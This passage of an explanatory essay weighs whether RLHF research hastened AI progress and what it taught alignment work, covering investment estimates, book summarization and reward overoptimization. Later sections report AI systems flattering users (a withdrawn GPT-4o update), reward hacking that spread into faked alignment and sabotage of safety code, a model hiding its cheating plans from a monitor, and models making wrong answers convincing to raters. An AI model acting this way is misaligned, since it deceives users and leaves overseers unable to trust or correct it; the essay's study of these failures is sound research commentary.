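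Microsoft had reasons besides ChatGPT to take OpenAI seriously. It had already seen GPT-4 that summer. Sometime in 2022, before the $10 billion investment, its chief executive Satya Nadella wrote to senior colleagues that he didn't want Microsoft to "end up as IBM and OpenAI as Microsoft", according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. ChatGPT may still have helped to close the deal or increased the amount, since the terms were not final in January.

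OpenAI's valuations support Christiano's doubt that ChatGPT's reception raised the company's value by $10 billion. In 2021, employees and investors could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at nearly $20 billion, and the January 2023 talks valued it at about $29 billion. All of OpenAI's progress in between, including GPT-3.5 and the still unreleased GPT-4, had therefore added about $9 billion. Habryka replied that he had meant investment in AI as a whole, most of it at Google and in the rest of the industry.

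### Growth since 2023

Later spending is far larger than the sums in the 2023 discussion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the *Financial Times* and reported by Tom's Hardware. GeekWire reported that Microsoft came to own 27% of OpenAI, and that OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

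If ChatGPT were responsible for even 5% of the capital spending planned for 2026, it would account for $36 billion in that year alone. Habryka's $10 billion would then look far too low, and if the effect lasted for years, the duration in the formula would also be longer. But nobody knows whether 5% is right, and ChatGPT's share gets harder to estimate every year. By 2026 these companies were also responding to stronger models, to revenue from programming tools and to one another. Some of the money pays for data centres that they would have needed for other purposes.

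Attributing the whole increase in spending after November 2022 to the safety team would also overstate the team's effect. Some of the spending would have happened without ChatGPT, some of ChatGPT's effect would have happened without RLHF, and some of RLHF's contribution would have come from other laboratories.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella has claimed credit on a similar scale. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, he said he was proud that Microsoft had taken a risk on OpenAI when nobody else would, and had helped to "start all the innovation that the industry has today" (The Indian Express). Microsoft already hoped for a return of $92 billion in early 2023, according to planning documents reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If Microsoft's money, OpenAI's chatbot and the safety team's method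 each get credit for the whole boom, Christiano's complaint about the shares applies again.

GPT-4 is a reason to discount ChatGPT's effect further. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought GPT-4 would probably have caused the excitement if ChatGPT hadn't. If so, withholding ChatGPT would have delayed the boom by a few months at most, unless ChatGPT's success led OpenAI to release GPT-4 earlier. But a trained model still has to be made into a product, and Microsoft's trouble with Bing in February 2023 suggests that an early version of GPT-4 still needed a lot of work.

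This argument helps defend the release of ChatGPT more than it helps defend the research. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF. Without RLHF, customers would have used a GPT-4 trained some other way, and whether it would have attracted as much attention depends on how well it could have imitated good answers.

### More competitors and weaker regulation

Habryka was most concerned that ChatGPT would increase the number of companies trying to build powerful AI. He saw Google and Microsoft as less careful than the labs that had led the field until then, and he expected regulation to be much harder to pass once both had committed to AI. Estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive don't include these effects.

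Another participant thought the effect on regulation could be the opposite. Very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't, even if the rules slow everyone down. Sudden changes in art and writing might also make the public more willing to support controls.

Competition can also affect timelines, and estimates that include it tend to be larger. In 2023, one forum participant guessed that Anthropic's existence alone had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, because each new feature it offered put pressure on OpenAI to respond. That is about 13 to 22 weeks, somewhat more than Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT. Any such speedup can't be attributed to ChatGPT, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT launched. But if one extra competitor might matter that much and ChatGPT brought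 in several, Habryka's estimate could be too low.

Larger estimates often come from imagining a history without much more than RLHF. In one discussion, a participant recalled hearing someone suggest that people worried about AI safety had brought powerful AI forward by more than a decade, mainly through their part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to Sam Altman or to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. It argues that founding these laboratories did speed up progress, but that people who blame safety advocates forget that, without them, the leading companies might not have started with a focus on safety. The essay is openly speculative and warns against building too much on "fictional evidence". Neither claim gives an estimate for RLHF, because most of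 the history they remove happened before the method existed or had nothing to do with it.

### Would a delay have lasted?

Christiano thinks most of the time gained by avoiding RLHF would have been lost later, when people noticed how good language models were and rushed to catch up. This is the overhang argument again, with investment as well as chips as the unused resource. He would rather the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump.

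Christiano estimated this effect in an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He guessed that if the world slowed AI development by a year at that point, it would later lose half of that year, or perhaps two-thirds, because researchers would make the easy improvements faster. The net delay would then be four to six months. If the same rate applied to Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, and Habryka had not already allowed for it, about 3 to 8 weeks would remain.

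The argument is weakest on chips. Nvidia and its suppliers expanded partly because the boom created demand, so delaying the boom would also have delayed some of the hardware that could make a later jump so large. Christiano accepted this point when discussing a complete pause. He thought Nvidia probably couldn't keep increasing production without customers, and that a pause would do harm if Nvidia could. In another discussion, a supporter of early scaling conceded that the boom had made AI chips arrive sooner, but still expected earlier language models to make the later stages of progress more gradual.

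Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 did less harm than losing a week later would, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risks in 2018. He told Patel that the world was preparing for powerful AI much faster than before ChatGPT, and that he was glad governments were already discussing it. If neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had caught the public's attention, GPT-4.5 might have, with less time left before AI systems became dangerous.

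He still thought that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done harm on balance by speeding up AI development, though much less than the same acceleration would have done without the public attention. By late 2023 he had come to favour slowing down, even if much of the time gained would later be lost, because enough policy work was under way to make good use of the rest.

Early warning is a benefit of ChatGPT, so RLHF deserves only part of the credit for it, after the same deductions that apply to the harm. Christiano believes imitation would have produced nearly the same chatbot, in which case it would also have produced nearly the same warning. Habryka holds RLHF much more responsible for the race, so by the same reasoning he would have to give it more credit for the warning.

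## What did alignment research gain?

Any early warning that RLHF provided was a side effect. The safety team built RLHF as a step towards better methods, so its value to alignment depends largely on what researchers did with it afterwards.

### The case for building it

Christiano's defence rests on a view he has held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they would like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people find consequences hard to judge and a system might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Safety researchers call the second problem a treacherous turn.

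Christiano argues that researchers can't work productively on harder problems until they have solved the basic ones. Few people will listen to a warning that RLHF would leave a problem unsolved if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Researchers can make reasonable arguments about how the method will eventually fail, but they learn more by building it. He thinks much of the earlier alignment work would have mattered only if human feedback had turned out to need impractical amounts of data.

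InstructGPT is a modest example of what alignment researchers learned by building a model. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer accepted the premise and gave several theories. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately. They suspected that the first answer arose because the training data contained too few questions with false premises, and the second because the reward model had learned to favour hedging after they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The pumpkin answer would have been hard to foresee from theory, but a product team would probably have noticed it too.

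Christiano also argues that debate and recursive reward modelling reuse the components of RLHF. The value of that reuse depends on how likely those proposals are to work.

Christiano also values the engineering experience. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice, even though some are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. Christiano thinks researchers can build complicated systems in small steps. He worries that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, they would never learn to put their ideas into practice. Former members of OpenAI's safety team took their experience with them when they helped build Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant, so it contributed to competing chatbots as well as to research.

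Ouyang and colleagues also argued that alignment research benefited from real use. Earlier work had mostly consisted of theory, small artificial tasks and experiments on public datasets, whereas InstructGPT had customers who could show what worked. The researchers acknowledged that this approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They considered it an advantage that the feedback loop "forces us to keep pace with progress in machine learning", but this also gives safety researchers a reason to want access to the largest models, and perhaps to help build them.

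A critic who debated Christiano in December 2022 doubted that alignment research could have good feedback loops. He thought its central concepts were too abstract to test, and that methods that worked in the laboratory would fail once AI systems could use the internet and store notes there. Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly produce reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted) in the laboratory and then measure whether a remedy worked. He thought there was a better than even chance that they could do the same for deceptive alignment (behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later), if this turned out to be a real problem.

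### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI's alignment team soon tried to go beyond plain RLHF. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose a task that people can't judge quickly. A labeler would normally have to read a whole book before judging a summary of it, and the training books, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words.

The researchers used a simple form of amplification. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. Labelers judged each summary only against the text it was based on, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting judgments on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

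"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, ratings that labelers sometimes gave to human summaries too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's and often read like lists of events.

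Some mistakes came from dividing the task. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Given only that passage, the model summarized it as a marriage proposal.

Training on the higher levels, which combine summaries, also disappointed the researchers. Models trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labelers had supervised a task they couldn't have judged directly, but the project provided only weak evidence that amplification would work on harder problems.

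The project also compared imitation with RLHF using similar amounts of human work, which the 2020 summarization paper and the InstructGPT paper did not do. This was possible because the same trained labelers wrote example summaries of passages and compared the model's outputs. With a 6-billion-parameter model, RLHF with 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation of 10,000 examples. RLHF with 10,000 of each clearly beat imitation of 20,000 examples.

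Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as written examples. At that rate, the data for the better RLHF model took about two-thirds as long to collect as the data for the imitation model. This counts against a later claim by Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, that imitation works nearly as well, at least once labelers have written many thousands of good examples. However, it is a single result on short passages.

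The recursive method also worked without RLHF. Wu and colleagues trained one version by imitation alone, and it still produced summaries of whole books. The RLHF version was significantly better at 175 billion parameters and better by a smaller margin at 6 billion.

### How far can developers trust a reward model?

Stiennon and colleagues had shown in 2020 that training a model too hard against a reward model makes its summaries worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure when this happens and by how much. That takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human judges.

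The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one.

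Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gold score R closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces them. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score R peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4.

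The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 148 responses. With these made-up constants, picking the best of 5,000 would give a gold score of only about 0.86, even though the small reward model would give the chosen response a higher score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

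Larger reward models withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance, d, from their starting points. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers tested only these two sizes.

OpenAI had relied on the KL penalty since 2019, but in these experiments it had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

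They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh feedback. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final score rises by β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its training labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might fail for systems that could.

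*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, it found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, and that a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well. Simplifying RLHF therefore did not remove overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for it. Such a law would help a developer decide how much human feedback to buy.

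This line of research depended on RLHF more than any other follow-up work did. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts, written examples and reward model. The underlying worry is much older, and the 2026 paper traces it to Norbert Wiener in 1960, but RLHF gave researchers a realistic system in which to measure the problem.

### Sycophancy, in tests and in a product

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used language models to write many test questions about model behaviour. Some questions began with a user describing their views, to check whether the model changed its answer to match.

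Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) draw on that work in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of RLHF's faults. They report that sycophancy can get worse as models grow, that it also appears in models that have only been pretrained, and that RLHF has not cured it and sometimes amplifies it. It was still unclear how much sycophancy RLHF causes. Perez's team could have discovered sycophancy without RLHF, but they needed models trained with it to find out that RLHF, the usual remedy, did not fix the problem.

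In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

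The incident showed how one reward could upset the balance among several, which supports the claim that real users reveal things theory can't. Researchers have since used it, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites both of OpenAI's published explanations. But the incident also shows that a company can overlook a fault that researchers have already named and measured. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

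### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment close to what Christiano had predicted in 2022. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code for safety research.

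The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent, when it carried out tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting did more to stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

The researchers needed RLHF to find that the repair was incomplete, but not to produce the original cheating, because the reward came from automatic tests. They had taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it would happen without that teaching.

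Some critics object to experiments of this kind even when they succeed. One told Christiano that a laboratory system will resemble a dangerous future system only if it gets its abilities in a similar way, so a researcher who builds a convincing example may also have found a way to make AI more capable. Christiano answered that researchers need to recreate the motive for a treacherous turn, which they can do with weak systems and weak overseers.

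### Does RLHF hide problems?

Critics who think RLHF leaves hidden faults in place also fear that developers will stop searching for the cause once the symptoms are gone.

Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thinks RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. He also doubts that leaving faults visible would push companies towards deeper solutions, because they would adopt RLHF later or find a cruder way to patch the faults.

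The evidence from 2025 supports part of each argument. After RLHF, Anthropic's model looked safe in chats but was still unsafe as an agent. OpenAI found something similar in March 2025 with a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised these written plans during training, the model learned to leave them out but often went on cheating. The penalty came from another AI system, not from human raters, but any training that punishes the visible sign of a fault carries the same danger.

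The researchers found these effects by comparing models before and after the training, as Christiano said they could. Outsiders usually don't have the intermediate versions, so his reply is much stronger for researchers inside the companies.

### What raters can't see

A related objection is that RLHF rewards what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the camera and the object, because the raters saw a flat image and couldn't tell the difference. They also cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

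In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested RLHF on difficult reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people with limited time approved of the model's answers more often, though the answers were no more likely to be correct. The model had become better at making wrong answers convincing, so people spotted fewer of its mistakes.

Another weakness of comparisons is that they record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Casper and colleagues imagine raters who always value action A at 1. The raters value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. They therefore prefer A 60% of the time, even though B's average value is 4 and A's is 1.

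In the survey, a problem is "tractable" if better versions of RLHF could solve it and "fundamental" if solving it would require a different approach. The table lists some of the main problems and what has happened since.

| Problem | Classification in 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have biases, and models learn to pander to them | Tractable | OpenAI still had to withdraw a sycophantic update in 2025 |
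| People can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Automatic checks replace raters in much of mathematics and programming, but not for most other requests |
| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | In 2024, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing |
| Models exploit an imperfect reward | Fundamental | The same pattern appears in methods without a reward model |
| Good behaviour in training may not carry over to real use | Fundamental | In 2025, a model was safe in chats but not as an agent |

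Casper and colleagues note that many of these problems are not unique to RLHF. They recommend using several safety measures with different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses.

Christiano accepts that models trained with RLHF will probably seek high ratings by whatever means work. Debate and amplification were meant to counter this. If RLHF has dangers that other methods lack, he thinks studying those dangers is far more likely to prevent them than hoping that nobody ever uses RLHF.

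### Did it lower the field's standards?

Some critics believe that no method based on human judgments can align a very powerful system. They think that calling RLHF a first step is misleading and weakens a consensus that alignment researchers should defend. Christiano says this would be a strong argument if its premise were true, because most of the benefits he claims would then not exist.

He doesn't accept the premise. Most of the reasons for expecting failure apply to systems that are better than people, and he thinks nobody knows how much better they would have to be. He considers deceptive alignment an open question. In his view, the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

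One forum participant wrote that in 2019 he had thought it plausible that a model would need something like debate to behave as well as GPT-4 does, but that plain RLHF with a careful supervisor turned out to be enough. He argued that if RLHF keeps working a little beyond human level, the resulting systems could help align their successors.

Another participant said that GPT-4 had behaved much as he expected. He thought RLHF would fail in systems that understand their own situation and pursue goals independently, and that such systems would be too clever to fail in an obviously foolish way. A third suggested that RLHF's success might be bad news, because an early, obvious failure would have forced companies to develop methods that keep working as AI improves.

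Christiano shares some of the critics' concern about standards. He rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and says each project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure. His examples of such work include preventing rare but disastrous mistakes, getting correct answers where people can't easily check them, and building small laboratory versions of dangerous behaviour. Gao and colleagues' study meets that standard more easily than work that only makes a chatbot more pleasant. But researchers apply the standard to their own projects, so it is a weak safeguard against the wishful thinking that critics suspect.

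### Could the team have waited?

AI companies were always going to want systems that do what customers ask. Some people in the safety community therefore ask why its few researchers didn't leave RLHF to product teams and study the problems RLHF wouldn't solve. One answer is that safety researchers may pursue goals a product team wouldn't. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety laboratory, tried to make a story-writing model avoid violence almost without exception, a much stricter standard than most products need.

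Christiano says the gain was a head start on later problems. The objection to his work that he finds most compelling is that the team could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better with small models. Most of the follow-up research didn't work very well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models.

Christiano had hoped that Curie would be large enough for debate and similar methods, but he was off by a factor of about 100. Outside estimates put Curie at about 6.7 billion parameters. If he was counting parameters, these methods needed a model with roughly 670 billion, almost four times as many as GPT-3. The book project is consistent with this estimate, since its largest models had 175 billion parameters and gained little from training on the higher levels.

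Some alignment research didn't have to wait for larger models. In 2022, OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. This supports the hope that AI systems can help people supervise other AI systems. But the researchers trained the models by imitation rather than RLHF, so the result doesn't show that the field needed RLHF early.

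Christiano's belief that others would soon have built RLHF also limits the benefit he can claim. If they would have built it two years later, alignment researchers gained a two-year head start on work that depended on it. For debate and amplification, the models weren't good enough for much of that time. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when AI systems are much closer to being dangerous, so an early start is less useful, except for the skills and basic tools that researchers carry forward.

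Research on over-optimization is the best counterexample to the view that safety researchers should have waited to work on RLHF. Gao and colleagues got clear results from language models with 1.2 billion parameters and reward models with as few as 3 million, so they did not need anything larger than GPT-3. They published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so companies that adopted RLHF in 2023 could already read how a reward model fails when a language model is optimized too hard against it. If OpenAI's safety team had left RLHF to product teams, the study would probably have been published after the products were released.
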